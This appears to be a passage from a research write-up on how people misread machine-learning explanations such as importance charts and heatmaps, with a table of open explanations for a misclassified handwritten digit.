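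Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other about something it left open. For example, one chart showed how important each measurement was to a model's prediction of diabetes risk, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered that risk. Participants should therefore have answered "impossible to infer" to the statement that more insulin and a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk.

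Participants correctly judged 68 per cent of the statements about what this type of chart showed, and 85 per cent with a diagram of how two measurements affected the prediction. They did much worse on statements about what the explanations left open. Their best result there was 39 per cent, for explanations that described a change that would alter the prediction. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it 1.9 times on average.

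Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The difference was significant for two of the four explanation types, the importance charts and the descriptions of the whole model. People may make the same mistake with heatmaps, because a bright patch shows that a region mattered but not why, and they supply the reason themselves.

Most of these participants knew little about machine learning, unlike the software engineering researchers in the 2023 questionnaire. The study also shows people believing explanations too readily rather than rejecting good ones. But both mistakes can happen when people judge an explanation by whether it fits their idea of how a network should work. They may reject a heatmap that marks a speck even if the speck changed the output, and accept one that marks the word "stupid" even if the word made no difference.

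How strongly acceptance suggests that an explanation is true depends on how often people accept false explanations, which the questionnaire did not measure. Suppose half of all explanations are true, and people accept 30 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. An accepted explanation then has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and a rejected one still has a 47 per cent chance.

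### What could explain the ninth digit

For digit 9, the published data rule out very little.

| Possible reason | Evidence for digit 9 |
|---|---|
| No property or contrast | Open. The experts didn't know which digit the network had output. |
| Missing property | Open. The feature map had only three properties. |
| Not a clear 5 | Partly ruled out. The image is a real digit, so no generator distorted it, but it may be ambiguous or mislabelled. |
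| Invisible pattern | Open. Nobody redrew the digit and ran the network again. |
| Unfaithful heatmap | Open. Nobody erased the marked pixels. |
| Training data or part of the network | Open. None of the three techniques examines either. |
| Several conditions | Open. The feature map gave three values together, but the cause may involve others. |
| Misjudgement | Open. Most of the experts accepted a heatmap for digit 2, so they could probably read one, but this doesn't show that they judged digit 9 correctly. |

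The labels are the easiest thing to check first. The classifier got only eleven 5s wrong in the test set, so the ten in the questionnaire were probably almost all of them. Northcutt and colleagues have published their corrected labels, and Zohdinasab and colleagues have published their code and data. Anyone who can identify the ten digits can look up whether crowd workers rejected any of the labels, then ask a few people who haven't seen the labels to read the digits.
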